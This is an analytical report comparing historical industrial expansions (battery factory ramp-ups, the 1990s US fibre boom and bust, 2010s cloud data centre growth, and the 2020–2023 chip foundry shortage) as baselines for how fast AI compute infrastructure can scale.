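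Use of vehicle batteries grew more than sevenfold from 2020 to 2025, or nearly 1.5x a year. Installed manufacturing capacity for all lithium-ion cells grew about 1.3x in 2025 and had more than tripled since the IEA's 2023 edition. From 2015 to 2024, world lithium demand grew sixfold, or 1.22x a year. Battery production must have grown faster, because glass and grease makers already used a lot of lithium in 2015.

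Announcements are especially unreliable in Europe. *Feasibility of meeting future battery demand via domestic cell production in Europe* (Link, Schneider et al.) lists 144 existing and planned projects with a combined capacity of 2.55 TWh a year by 2030. It then runs 1,000 simulations, varying each project's chance of going ahead, delays, machine use and scrap rate. In half of the simulations, European factories produced between 0.93 and 1.04 TWh in 2030, about 40% of the announced total. Even that would require output to grow 1.55–1.68x a year, close to the growth rates seen in wartime and other emergencies.

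That estimate may be too high, since the project list dates from January 2024. Fraunhofer ISI's *Forecasting the ramp-up of battery cell production in Europe* later counted more than 700 GWh (0.7 TWh) of delayed or cancelled projects. The simulations allowed for some failures, but not for a loss of confidence that affected many projects at once.

### From an empty site to good cells

A factory goes through four stages, and the last two usually receive less attention than the building work.

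1. **Building.** Contractors put up the shell and connect power and water. A battery factory also needs rooms with very dry air, because moisture damages the cells.
2. **Tool installation.** Engineers install the machines and connect them into production lines.
3. **Qualification.** The factory makes trial batches, and customers test the cells before accepting them. The lines run slowly and scrap a lot of what they make.
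4. **Yield improvement.** Yield is the share of production that is good enough to sell. Engineers find the causes of defects and gradually run the lines faster.

Defects in battery cells are expensive to trace. One machine coats metal foil with the active material, and others cut the foil, stack or wind it, fill the cell with liquid electrolyte and charge it for the first time. A fault in the coating may not appear until the cell is finished, after the line has made thousands more cells with the same fault.

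Companies usually state a factory's capacity as its nameplate capacity, the amount it could make if everything worked as designed. Link and colleagues estimated the useful output of each project by reducing that figure for slow running and for scrap. In simplified form:

good output = nameplate capacity × share of designed throughput reached × (1 − scrap rate)

The following figures are invented, but they show how the calculation works for a factory with a nameplate capacity of 20 GWh a year.

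| Year of production | Share of designed throughput | Scrap rate | Good output (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 4.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 20% | 8.0 |
| 3 | 70% | 10% | 12.6 |
| 4 | 80% | 8% | 14.7 |
| 5 | 85% | 5% | 16.2 |

The factory's full 20 GWh enters the capacity statistics when it opens, but its annual sales do not reach half that amount until its third year.

When an industry grows quickly, a larger share of its factories are new, so its good output is further below nameplate capacity. If every factory followed this path and total nameplate capacity doubled each year, half of all capacity would be in its first year. Good output would be 38% of nameplate capacity and would reach any given level about 17 months after nameplate capacity did. If nameplate capacity grew 1.3x a year, as battery capacity did in 2025, good output would be about 57% of it. Battery factories actually used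 about 40% of their capacity that year, so slow ramp-ups may explain much of the unused capacity, but some factories probably lacked orders.

The IEA says most battery factories can take more than five years from first production to get close to nameplate output, somewhat longer than in the example. The early years are also costly, since at a scrap rate of 30% a factory buys materials for 1.43 cells for each one it sells. The consultancy Roland Berger's *Two outlooks for the future of battery manufacturing in Europe* estimates that ramping up a 20 GWh factory costs a new European company about €1.5 billion more than it costs an established Asian one. The extra investment for equipment and buildings in Europe is smaller, at €0.9–1.1 billion.

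### A slow success and a failure

Tesla broke ground on its Nevada battery factory in June 2014. Panasonic, which had long experience with lithium-ion cells, ran the cell production lines and started them in January 2017. The plan was to make 35 GWh of cells a year by 2018. In April 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, complained that Panasonic's lines were running at only about 24 GWh a year and had been limiting production of the Model 3 car since the previous July. The factory was making about two-thirds of its planned output nearly five years after groundbreaking, even with an experienced operator and a guaranteed customer.

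The partnership eventually succeeded. Panasonic supplied more than 40% of the batteries in the American-made electric cars sold in 2025, according to the IEA, and its battery business had a profit margin of 14%. Without American tax credits, that business would reportedly have lost money in 2024.

Tesla has found it harder to make its own cells. It started large-scale production in 2023 and still buys most of its batteries from other companies. Excluding joint ventures with Asian producers, North American companies own over 35% of nameplate battery capacity in the United States, most of it Tesla's, but they produced only about 3% of the batteries in electric vehicles sold in 2025.

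Northvolt was Europe's largest investment in a home-grown battery maker. Its first factory, in Skellefteå in northern Sweden, assembled its first cell in December 2021. The company filed for restructuring in the United States in November 2024 and began insolvency proceedings in Sweden in March 2025. Fraunhofer ISI attributes this to ramp-up and quality problems, the loss of important investors and orders, and an attempt to do too many things at once. Northvolt had planned a 60 GWh factory in Heide, Germany, but Fraunhofer ISI no longer expected it to go ahead as planned.

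These problems probably made one another worse. A factory with poor yields delivers late, late deliveries drive customers away, and investors are reluctant to fund a factory without customers. Northvolt ran out of money less than three years after producing its first cell. The IEA estimates that a normal ramp-up can take more than five years, so low output alone would not have been unusual at that stage. Panasonic had more expertise than Northvolt, and more income from other sources, to get it through the same stage.

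### Construction times

Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months, or 6 to 9 months if demand is enormous and cost is not a constraint. In most Western countries it takes two years or more. Their estimate draws heavily on car assembly. It includes installing the production line but not the climb to full output, so it is a reasonable guide only to when a battery factory can make its first cells.

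Slower construction also means that a company has to predict demand further ahead. If a market grows 1.5x a year, it will be 1.5 times as large when a factory opens if construction takes one year, and 2.25 times as large if it takes two. If growth stops in the meantime, a company that planned for two years of growth will have overestimated demand by more than one that planned for one year.

Battery factories also cost more to build in Europe than in Asia. Roland Berger estimates that buildings cost three to five times as much and equipment 1.5 to 2 times as much, even for Asian companies that largely copy their existing factories. High spending on a Western factory therefore does not imply correspondingly high output.

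### The case records

| Entry | Solar panels | Lithium-ion battery cells |
|---|---|---|
| Demand shock | European subsidies from about 2004, later joined by low prices and Chinese demand. Output was already growing about 1.5x a year from 2000 to 2004 | Electric vehicles, especially after 2020, and more recently storage for power grids |
| Starting size | 1.2 GW in 2004 | Under 0.2 TWh of vehicle batteries in 2020 |
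| Average and peak multiple | 1.38x a year from 2004 to 2024, including 1.78x from 2006 to 2011. Best year about 1.9x. World flows | Nearly 1.5x a year for vehicle batteries from 2020 to 2025, and about 1.3x in 2025. World flows |
| Lead time | Usually about a year for a factory in China, two or more in the West | The same to build, then often more than five years to approach nameplate output |
| Slowest input | Polysilicon in the mid-2000s, then usually buyers | Good output from new factories outside China. Worldwide, buyers |
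| End of growth | Subsidy cuts in 2011–2013. Growth slowed again from 2024 in an oversupplied market | Still growing in 2025, with surplus capacity |

Both solar booms ran short of buyers, so the solar multiples are lower bounds. The surplus in battery capacity points the same way.

### How cells and panels differ from advanced chips

Solar cell factories screen-print metal contacts onto wafers, with tolerances measured in micrometres. Makers of advanced chips work in nanometres, a thousand times smaller, and a new chip factory needs years of process development before its yields are good. Putting up the building as fast as Chinese builders do would therefore save only part of the factory's lead time.

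Chipmaking equipment is also harder to get. A company entering the solar business can buy a complete set of machines from Chinese suppliers, but a foundry making the most advanced chips has to order its lithography machines from ASML. No amount of competition among foundries would directly increase ASML's output.

Suppliers are more willing to overbuild when they have more competitors. The five largest panel makers produced about 48% of the world's panels in 2024, and any of them that held back would have lost sales to the others. Batteries are more concentrated. The largest maker, CATL of China, had slightly higher revenue in 2024 than the three big Korean makers and Panasonic combined, but it still has strong rivals. TSMC makes nearly all AI chips, so it risks much less by waiting to expand. According to the IEA, the few companies that make large power transformers, which are also hard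 to make, similarly avoid holding large surpluses. Unless AI chip buyers take on some of the risk themselves, they therefore can't count on suppliers to build factories that may not be needed, as solar buyers could.

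## The telecom fibre boom, 1996–2001

In the late 1990s American telecom companies also built far ahead of demand. Odlyzko estimates in *What caused the telecom crash* that the potential capacity of the country's long-distance fibre networks grew about 500-fold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, while demand grew about fourfold. The amount of fibre in the ground grew only fivefold, but new equipment multiplied what each fibre could carry by about 100.

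### Trenches and lasers

An optical fibre is a thin strand of glass that carries data as pulses of light, and a cable holds dozens or hundreds of them. To lay a long-distance cable, a company must get permission to cross the land, known as rights of way, and then dig. The fibre can't carry data until the company adds lasers and receivers at the ends and amplifiers along the route. The industry calls fibre with this equipment "lit" and fibre without it "dark".

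Digging was slow. Qwest, one of the new long-distance companies, used special railway cars that dug a trench beside the track and laid about a mile of fibre a day, according to *Lightning strikes*, a report from a trade show. At that speed, building the new long-distance routes of 1999 would have taken about 140 such machines working every day of the year. In cities, companies dug up the same streets repeatedly. The mayor of Washington, D.C., imposed a moratorium on trenching because it disrupted traffic so much, according to Gerena, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond.

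Digging trenches cost far more than fibre, so companies laid more fibre than they needed and often left an empty duct beside it. *Identity Crisis* (Dunay, 2000) reports that the average new long-distance cable held 40 fibres in 1997 and 82 in 1998. The amount of fibre laid per year more than doubled over that period, but because each cable held about twice as many fibres, the length of new routes must have grown by only about a tenth.

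Equipment improved much faster. Wavelength-division multiplexing sends many channels through one fibre at once, each in a slightly different colour of light. *Fiber Deployment Update End of Year 1996*, Kraushaar's survey for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), gives 1.76 gigabits a second as an example of what one pair of fibres could carry. By late 2002 a single fibre could carry 80 channels of 10 gigabits a second each, about 450 times as much, according to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*. Companies could usually add this capacity without reopening the trench, one channel at a time, as customers appeared. Some older fibre was poorly suited to the new equipment, which is partly why AT&T and other established companies planned to lay new cable beside their old routes.

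### How fast each part grew

Long-distance companies had already expanded their fibre networks rapidly once, in the 1980s. By Kraushaar's figures, their routes grew from 32,000 km in 1985 to 115,000 km in 1988, or 1.5x a year, and then by less than 5% a year until 1995. At the end of 1996 they had 172,000 km of routes containing 4.7 million km of fibre.

The second boom started because the web brought the public onto the internet in 1995 and 1996, and the Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened the industry to more competition. The number of companies with long-distance fibre networks grew from 16 in 1991 to nearly 50 by 2000. Some of them, like Qwest, paid for part of their construction by selling dark fibre to other telecom companies.

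| Measure (United States unless stated) | Period | Total multiple | Average a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by telecom providers | 1996–2000 | 2.1 | 1.2x |
| New long-distance routes laid per year | 1998–2000 | 1.9 | 1.4x |
| Long-distance fibre laid per year | 1997–2000 | 5.6 | 1.8x |
| Long-distance fibre installed | end of 1997–2001 | 5 | 1.5x |
| Potential capacity of each fibre | end of 1997–2001 | 100 | 3.2x |
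| Potential capacity of the whole network | end of 1997–2001 | 500 | 4.7x |
| Undersea capacity, world | 1996–2001 | 140 | 2.7x |
| Demand for long-distance capacity | end of 1997–2001 | 4 | 1.4x |

The spending figures come from the trade group USTelecom and include local, mobile and cable networks. Dunay's figures for new routes and fibre include a forecast for 2000, made in March of that year. The undersea figure, from the FCC's *Telecommunications @ the Millennium* (2000), is also partly a forecast.

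The network's potential capacity grew so fast because its two sources of growth multiplied each other:

5 times the fibre × 100 times the capacity per fibre = 500 times the capacity

Potential capacity is what the network could carry if every fibre had the best equipment available. Companies never bought most of that equipment, so nobody paid for a 500-fold expansion. Spending is also a poor guide to how much capacity grew. Doms (2003) notes in *Communications Equipment* that the official price index for communications equipment rose 0.2% a year from 1991 to 2000, although studies of particular products found steep falls. Prices of equipment for office computer networks, for example, fell 17.5% a year from 1995 to 2000. A dollar in 2000 therefore bought much more capacity than the official statistics implied.

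### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

Many people in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every three months or every 100 days. Dreazen's Wall Street Journal article *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* traces the figure to UUNet, the internet subsidiary of the telecom company WorldCom. A 1997 paper by the software company Inktomi quoted UUNet's chief scientist, the US Commerce Department repeated the claim in 1998, and the FCC was still using it in February 2000. People familiar with UUNet told Dreazen that it had routinely counted its network's capacity as traffic. WorldCom later said the figure had always referred to capacity.

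Odlyzko, then a researcher at AT&T, had been publishing a much lower estimate with his colleague Kerry Coffman since 1998. Traffic had doubled every three or four months in 1995 and 1996, but from 1997 it roughly doubled each year. They gave a range of 1.7x to 2.5x a year because most internet companies kept their traffic figures secret. J.P. Morgan and McKinsey, relying partly on their work, also estimated about 2x. The consulting firm RHK estimated 3x, still far below the 12.5x a year implied by doubling every 100 days.

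Simple arithmetic rules out the popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* starts from the 15 terabytes a month that the main American network carried at the end of 1994. Doubling every three months for six years would have multiplied that traffic by almost 17 million. Divided among 500 million users, a generous estimate for 2000, it would have come to about 1.5 million bits a second per person, around the clock. Most users had modems with a maximum speed of 28,000 bits a second and were typically online for less than an hour a day.

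Even the correct rate applied only to the internet, which used about 10% of long-distance capacity at the end of 1997. Private lines and other business data services used 45% and were growing 40% a year. Telephone calls used the other 45% and were growing 10% a year. Four years of growth at these rates gives Odlyzko's fourfold increase:

0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 1.6 + 1.7 + 0.7 = 4.0

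If internet traffic had instead doubled every 100 days, it would have grown about 25,000-fold in those four years. The internet alone would have needed capacity for 2,500 times the traffic that the whole network carried in 1997. Anyone who believed in this growth rate would have thought even a 500-fold expansion much too small.

James Crowe, the head of the new long-distance company Level 3, told financial analysts when presenting the results for the third quarter of 2000 that rapid doubling proved that the supply of American fibre could not meet demand within the next few years. Another common argument was that new capacity would create its own demand. In 1998 the Wall Street analyst Jack Grubman wrote that "no matter how much bandwidth is available, it will get used".

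Odlyzko also had evidence against that. Traffic from the United States to the Swiss academic network grew 88% a year for almost five years. The link was badly congested in late 1998, so the Swiss tripled its capacity in December. Traffic grew a little faster briefly, then returned to its usual growth rate. One academic network can't represent all internet users, but Odlyzko and Coffman found similar growth at many other institutions.

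It is less clear how much of the boom the false claim caused. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) attributes the boom to changes in technology and regulation, which also made demand very hard to forecast. Better information was available to anyone who looked. In March 2000 Dunay predicted that long-distance companies would lay less fibre every year until 2004, and he warned that national networks had not yet proved profitable. Companies also had a reason to build even if they doubted the claim, because each hoped to take customers from the others.

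### The bust

Telecom providers' capital spending peaked at $118 billion in 2000 and was still $112 billion in 2001. According to an RHK analyst in Lightwave's *Surviving the crunch in capital expenditures*, many companies could not stop spending because they had signed two- to three-year contracts to complete their networks. Spending fell to $57 billion in 2003, less than half the peak.

By 2002 bandwidth prices had fallen an average of 65% a year for two years, to about an eighth of their earlier level. Dreazen reported that most long-distance data companies had filed for bankruptcy. Global Crossing and WorldCom were among the failures. Level 3 survived, but its shares lost more than 95% of their value. According to Noam (2006), the industry had built up over $1 trillion in debt worldwide and stabilised in 2004.

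The research firm TeleGeography estimated that companies were using only 2.7% of the fibre installed in the United States. It separately estimated that about 10% of fibres carried traffic, and that those fibres had only 10% of their channels lit. These shares exaggerate the waste, because much of the unused fibre was cheap glass that companies had added while the trench was open. Companies wasted more money by digging duplicate trenches.

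Undersea cables had less spare capacity, since a cable can power only a limited number of amplifiers. Companies had lit about 22% of the potential capacity across the Atlantic, but under 4% on routes within Asia. Old cables were also becoming obsolete. In 2002 operators retired the first transatlantic fibre cable, whose entire capacity was about an eighteenth of what one channel on a new cable could carry.

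The industry overbuilt the long-distance network but not the connections to homes and offices, which customers were waiting for. Laser Focus World called these connections the real bottleneck, and users with slow modems could never have filled the long-distance network.

The surplus had no clear end date. If demand had kept growing 1.4x a year and equipment had stopped improving, companies would have needed about eleven years to go from using 2.7% of the fibre to all of it. But equipment kept improving, so fibres already lit could carry more traffic, and some of the dark fibre may never have come into use. Investment took longer to recover than the companies did. USTelecom's *2023 Broadband Capex Report* (2024) shows that spending did not pass its 1999 level until 2022. USTelecom's *2024 Broadband Capex Report* (2025) puts 2024 spending at $89.6 billion, which was still below the 2000 peak,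 even without adjusting for inflation.

| Entry | American long-distance fibre |
|---|---|
| Demand shock | The growth of the web in 1995–96 and the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Routes grew about 1.1x in 1996 |
| Starting size | 172,000 km of routes and 4.7 million km of fibre at the end of 1996 |
| Average and peak multiple | Fibre laid per year, 1.8x a year from 1997 to 2000, with a best year of 2.2x in 1998. National flows, partly forecast |
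| Lead time | Two to three years for a national network |
| Slowest input | Digging and rights of way for new routes |
| End of growth | Customers were too few, and investors stopped paying |

The growth multiples show how fast companies could lay fibre when capital was cheap, but not how long investors would keep providing it. From 1997 to 1999 the amount of fibre laid each year grew 1.9x a year. If that trend had continued, companies would have laid seven times as much in 2002 as in 1999, but total telecom investment in 2002 was more than a fifth lower than in 1999.

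### The comparison with AI

AI data centres also combine slow construction with equipment that improves quickly. Land, buildings and power connections correspond to the fibre trenches, and chips to the optical equipment. Spending is also comparable as a share of American GDP. Telecom investment was a little over 1% in 2000, and spending on computing infrastructure reached 1.4% in early 2026.

Chips improve far more slowly than optical equipment did. At the 1.35x a year that AI 2027 assumes, chip performance would grow 3.3-fold in four years, compared with 100-fold for optical equipment. Hardware improvements alone are therefore unlikely to create a surplus of AI compute as suddenly as they created one in fibre. More efficient software might, if it greatly reduced the computing power needed for each task and demand did not rise to match.

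AI companies also have little reason to leave chips idle, because chips are the most expensive part of an AI data centre and lose value quickly. They typically put new chips into service within months. Spare fibre, by contrast, cost almost nothing to add. Bandwidth became much cheaper as the fibre surplus grew, whereas in 2025 and 2026 buyers competed for scarce memory and wafers.

However, a busy chip is weaker evidence of demand than a busy fibre. Traffic on a fibre came from people using the network, but an AI company can keep its chips fully occupied by training its own models with investors' money. Chip sales also don't show how much customers are using AI, just as UUNet's capacity did not show how much traffic it carried. Better evidence would be how much customers pay for AI services and whether chip rental prices fall as new data centres open.

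## Cloud data centres in the 2010s

The companies that build most AI data centres spent the 2010s building data centres for online shopping, social networks, video and business software. They expanded quickly but, unlike the fibre companies, fairly steadily. Their record shows how fast data centre capacity normally grew before the AI boom.

### Who built the large sites

Cloud computing lets a business rent computing power over the internet instead of buying its own servers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply it from hyperscale data centres, very large sites that each run one company's services on thousands of servers. The market research firm IDC says a hyperscale site has at least 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Synergy Research Group* (2019). Synergy, another research firm, instead counts the large data centres of 20 companies with big cloud, online shopping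 or social media businesses.

Synergy Research Group's *Microsoft, Amazon and Google Account for Over Half of Today's 600 Hyperscale* (2021) counts 597 hyperscale data centres worldwide at the end of 2020. Microsoft, Amazon and Google ran more than half of them, and Facebook, Apple, Alibaba and Tencent ran some of the rest. More than 70% of the sites were in buildings that the companies leased or that their partners owned, so other firms did much of the construction.

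The number of hyperscale sites tripled between the start of 2013 and the autumn of 2019, when it reached 504. From the start of 2013 to the end of 2020 it grew about 1.17x a year. That rate is probably a little high, because Synergy seems to have added older sites to its list. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Reaches 541 in Mid-2020* (2020) counts 56 fewer sites than Synergy's total six months later, yet companies opened only 52 sites in all of 2020. They opened 111 in 2019 and 2020 together, which implies growth of about 1.11x a year over those two years.

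A count of sites also doesn't measure their size. TechInsights' *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* reports that the number of sites grew about as fast from 2020 to 2024 as before, although new sites were getting larger.

### Spending and servers

Google spent $757 million on data centres in the third quarter of 2010. Data Center Knowledge's *Google Spending Soars on Real Estate Deal* puts its fourth-quarter spending at about $650 million, excluding the $1.9 billion that Google reportedly paid for a New York office building. Spending over the two quarters was therefore at an annual rate of $2.8 billion. Google's parent company, Alphabet (2021), reported capital expenditure of $22.3 billion for 2020, about eight times as much, which implies growth of 1.23x a year. The 2020 figure includes offices, so data centre spending probably grew somewhat more slowly.

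The growth was uneven. Alphabet spent more in 2019 than in 2020, and Google's quarterly spending had earlier varied between $140 million and $840 million. A single data centre project cost $200–600 million, so starting or finishing one could change the total considerably.

Amazon's accounts are harder to use. Amazon (2011) reported buying $979 million of fixed assets in 2010 and acquiring another $577 million through leases, so counting only purchases would miss more than a third of the total. This total was 2.2 times that of 2009, but it included warehouses for a shopping business whose sales had grown 40% in a year.

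Servers are a better measure of physical capacity. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), which Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory produced for the US government, estimates that American data centres held 14 million servers in 2014 and 21 million at the end of 2020, or growth of 1.07x a year. Some of this growth came from keeping servers longer. The estimate assumes that the average server's life rose from 4.4 years to 5, which would enlarge the stock by 14% even if sales stayed the same.

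The number of servers in large sites grew much faster than the total. In 2014, 20% of American servers were in hyperscale or colocation data centres, and by 2020 the share was 57%. (In a colocation data centre, a landlord provides space, power and cooling to companies that bring their own servers.) The number of servers in these two kinds of site rose from 2.8 million to about 12 million, or 1.27x a year, while the number everywhere else fell from about 11 million to 9 million.

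The figures for hyperscale sites alone are less certain. The 2024 report puts their share of servers at 8% in 2014 and 25% in 2020, which implies that the number of hyperscale servers grew 1.29x a year. The laboratory's 2016 report estimated 24% for 2014 and forecast 40% for 2020, which would imply growth of only 1.17x a year with the same server totals.

American customers bought between 2.8 and 3.4 million servers a year from the mid-2000s until 2016, but a growing share went to cloud companies instead of company server rooms. Much of the growth in large sites came from this shift, so for most of the decade cloud companies could expand without server makers increasing their total American sales.

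### Why electricity use hardly rose

*Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020) is the main study of the world's data centres in this period. Koomey, a co-author, summarised its results in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020). The number of compute instances grew 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, or 1.26x a year. A compute instance is a virtual machine, software that behaves like a separate computer, and one server can run many. Over the same period, data centres' electricity use rose only 6%, from 194 to 205 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours) a year, or from about 22 to 23 gigawatts of average power.

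Four factors account for the change in electricity use:

| Factor | 2018 relative to 2010 |
|---|---|
| Compute instances | 6.5 |
| Servers per instance | 0.2 |
| Equipment's electricity use per server | 1.08 |
| Total electricity per unit used by equipment | 0.75 |
| Electricity use (all four multiplied) | 1.06 |

The third factor is not in Koomey's summary but follows from the other figures. It includes storage and network equipment. The average server ran five times as many instances in 2018 as in 2010 but used only slightly more electricity.

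Better chips were one reason. The electricity a typical server used per computation fell by a factor of four, largely because of more efficient processors and lower idle power use, according to a passage of the study quoted by IFLScience. This gain overlaps with the fivefold fall in servers per instance, because a faster server can run more instances, so multiplying the two would wrongly imply that total electricity use fell by three-quarters.

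Companies also made fuller use of their servers. Virtualisation let them run several applications on one machine instead of giving each its own. *Data center growth in the United States* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2018) estimated that American servers used 14% of their processing capacity on average in 2010 and projected 28% for 2020. An idle server in 2010 still drew about 60% of its maximum power, so giving it more work added little to the electricity bill.

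Cooling became more efficient too. The standard measure is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches its computing equipment. At a PUE of 2, cooling and other overheads use as much electricity as the equipment. The average American data centre had a PUE of 1.9 in 2010, and the 2018 paper projected 1.51 for 2020. Large sites could often cool their servers with outside air instead of refrigeration.

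Moving work out of company server rooms combined these savings. For example, one server at a hyperscale site running at 45% of capacity could do the work of four company servers running at 10% each, with the extra 5% used by the software that lets the jobs share the machine. The power figures below use the 2018 paper's values for a common type of server in 2010.

| | Company server room | Hyperscale site |
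|---|---|---|
| Servers | 4 | 1 |
| Use of each server's capacity | 10% | 45% |
| Power drawn by the servers | 924 watts | 283 watts |
| PUE | 2.6 | 1.25 |
| Total power | 2,401 watts | 354 watts |

The hyperscale site needs about a seventh of the power, even with the same model of server. The 2018 paper found a similar gap between small company data centres and those of large service providers in 2010.

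Forecasters who ignored these savings greatly overestimated electricity use. *How much energy do data centers really use?* (Masanet and Lei, 2020) describes studies that scaled up older electricity figures by the growth in internet traffic or investment. Some concluded that data centres' electricity use might have doubled since 2010. Internet traffic was a poor guide to power demand because it had grown 11-fold by 2018, far more than electricity use.

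Estimates of how much electricity data centres use are still in dispute. For 2020, *How much energy do data centers use?* cites one global estimate of 196 TWh and another of 400 TWh. Even a rise from 194 TWh in 2010 to 400 TWh in 2020 would be growth of only 1.08x a year, far slower than the growth in computing.

### Savings that companies could make only once

Some of these improvements have a natural limit. A server cannot be more than 100% busy, PUE cannot fall below 1, and a company can close an inefficient server room only once. But chips can keep improving as long as engineers find ways to do more computing with the same electricity.

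The 2018 paper by Shehabi and colleagues separated the savings due to better chips from those due to other changes in data centres. It projected that American data centres would use 73 TWh of electricity in 2020. If chips had still improved but data centres had otherwise stayed as inefficient as in 2010, they would have used nearly 170 TWh. Fuller use of servers, lower idle power, better cooling and the move to large sites therefore cut electricity use by a factor of about 2.3. If every data centre had adopted the best known practices by 2020, use would have fallen to 45 TWh, a further reduction by a factor of only 1.6.

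In 2020 Koomey and his co-authors judged that the remaining efficiency gains could offset one more doubling of computing after 2018. Computing that grows 1.26x a year doubles in three years. Masanet and Lei warned that demand, especially from AI, might then grow faster than efficiency.

In the United States, data centres' electricity use was already rising. It was stable at about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016 but reached 76 TWh in 2018, above every scenario in the laboratory's 2016 report. Shehabi and colleagues' 2024 report attributes the change to growth in the number of servers and the spread of AI servers. But AI servers used less than 2 TWh in 2017, so ordinary servers probably accounted for most of the early increase. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) later revised the figures for past years slightly downwards and put use in 2024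 at 192 TWh.

American data centres nearly doubled their electricity use between 2000 and 2005, with growth of about 1.14x a year, so flat use was not the historical norm. A forecaster who extended the recent trend in 2005 would have overestimated demand in the 2010s, and doing the same in 2016 would have underestimated later demand.

### Building in phases

A cloud company usually builds a large campus in phases. It secures land and power for several halls, builds one or two, and adds the others as demand grows. It can wait until a hall is nearly ready before buying the servers, which lose value quickly. Until 2021, Alphabet spread the cost of its servers over only three years in its accounts.

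Companies planned well ahead. At the end of 2020 Synergy Research Group knew of 219 hyperscale sites that companies were planning or building, about four years' worth at that year's rate of 52 openings. In the autumn of 2019 the figure had been 151, or about three years' worth. Getting from an early plan to an open site therefore probably took about three to four years, or less if companies abandoned some of their plans. Construction alone took less time, since large data centres take around two years to build today and those of the 2010s were generally smaller.

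Steady growth made these lead times manageable. When capacity grew 1.27x a year, a company planning three years ahead needed to prepare for about twice its current capacity, whereas at 2.5x a year it would need to prepare for almost sixteen times its current capacity.

### The baseline

Total data centre electricity use understates how fast cloud companies added power, because old server rooms were closing at the same time. Worldwide, electricity use per server changed little. If the same was true of large American sites, their power demand grew about as fast as their number of servers, which rose 1.27x a year.

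Compute instances are also an imperfect measure of computing because they differ in size. The 2018 paper offers a rough alternative that accounts for processor speed, which makes it closer to what H100-equivalents measure. The number of processors in use in American servers, adjusted for how busy they were, nearly doubled between 2010 and 2017. Each processor also became much faster, so the paper estimates that computing grew about tenfold, or 1.4x a year.

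In the table, spending is a flow, and the other rows describe the installed stock or its use. "Large sites" are hyperscale and colocation data centres.

| | Measure | Period | Total multiple | Average a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Google's capital spending | late 2010–2020 | about 8 | 1.2x |
| Sites | Hyperscale data centres, world | start of 2013–end of 2020 | 3.6 | 1.17x |
| Servers | All data centres, United States | 2014–20 | 1.5 | 1.07x |
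| Servers | Large sites, United States | 2014–20 | 4.3 | 1.27x |
| Power | All data centres, world | 2010–18 | 1.06 | 1.01x |
| Power | All data centres, United States | 2014–18 | 1.3 | 1.06x |
| Power | Large sites, United States, estimated from servers | 2014–20 | about 4 | about 1.3x |
| Computing | Compute instances, world | 2010–18 | 6.5 | 1.26x |
| Computing | Work done by processors, United States, rough estimate | 2010–17 | about 10 | 1.4x |

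## Chip foundries and the shortage of 2020–2023

Cloud companies in the 2010s could plan years ahead because their demand grew steadily, but chipmakers faced a sudden jump in demand in 2020, when their factories (fabs) were already nearly full. Worldwide spending on fab equipment rose by about three-quarters between 2019 and 2022, yet capacity grew only about 7% a year from 2020 to 2023.

### Older and leading-edge production lines

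A foundry makes chips for many customers on the same machines. Some chip companies, such as Intel and Texas Instruments, run their own factories, or fabs, to make the chips they design. The industry names each generation of production process, called a node, after a length in nanometres (nm). For recent nodes the number is only a label, but a smaller number still means smaller and more densely packed transistors. AI chips and phone processors are made on leading-edge lines, which in 2021 were 5 nm.

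Older lines can run for decades, making chips that don't need the smallest transistors, such as those that control a car's brakes, manage a device's power supply or read a sensor. These chips are cheap because the foundry paid for the machines long ago. A company that built a new plant for the same chips would have to compete with the older lines while still paying for its own machines, so companies seldom build one. C.C. Wei said in April 2026 that TSMC had historically added no capacity to a node once the node reached its target.

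A shortage at one process node is also hard to relieve with capacity at another, because moving a car's chip to a newer process means redesigning and retesting it.

### How the shortage arose

Car sales collapsed in the spring of 2020, and car makers cancelled chip orders. People working and studying at home were buying more electronics, so foundries gave the freed capacity to electronics companies. When car sales recovered later that year, car makers had to wait behind customers who had already placed orders.

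Fabs ran at over 90% of capacity from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*, a survey of more than 150 companies published in January 2022. Because the machines need regular maintenance, this left almost no idle capacity. Fires, Covid closures and bad weather then reduced output. A power failure in Texas in February 2021 shut fabs belonging to Samsung, NXP and Infineon for several weeks, according to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.

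Buyers in the survey named the chips they had the most trouble getting. Median demand for these chips was up to 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019, though demand for chips in general probably rose less. Buyers' median stock of the named chips fell from 40 days' supply to less than 5, so a two-week closure at one overseas plant could stop a factory in the United States. Many buyers waited six months or more for deliveries. The US Department of Commerce reported that car makers built nearly 8 million fewer cars in 2021 than expected.

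The worst shortages were in chips made with older manufacturing processes. These included microcontrollers (the small processors in cars and medical devices), made at nodes from 40 to 250 nm, and power-management and other analog chips, made at nodes as old as 800 nm.

### Spending rose first

| Year | TSMC's capital expenditure | Wafers TSMC shipped | Growth in world spending on fab equipment | Growth in world capacity |
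|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $14.9 billion | – | – | – |
| 2020 | about $17 billion | – | 17% | – |
| 2021 | $30 billion | 14.2 million | 39% | 7.4% |
| 2022 | about $36 billion | 15.3 million | 9% | 7.7% |
| 2023 | $30.5 billion | 12.0 million | – | 5.5% |

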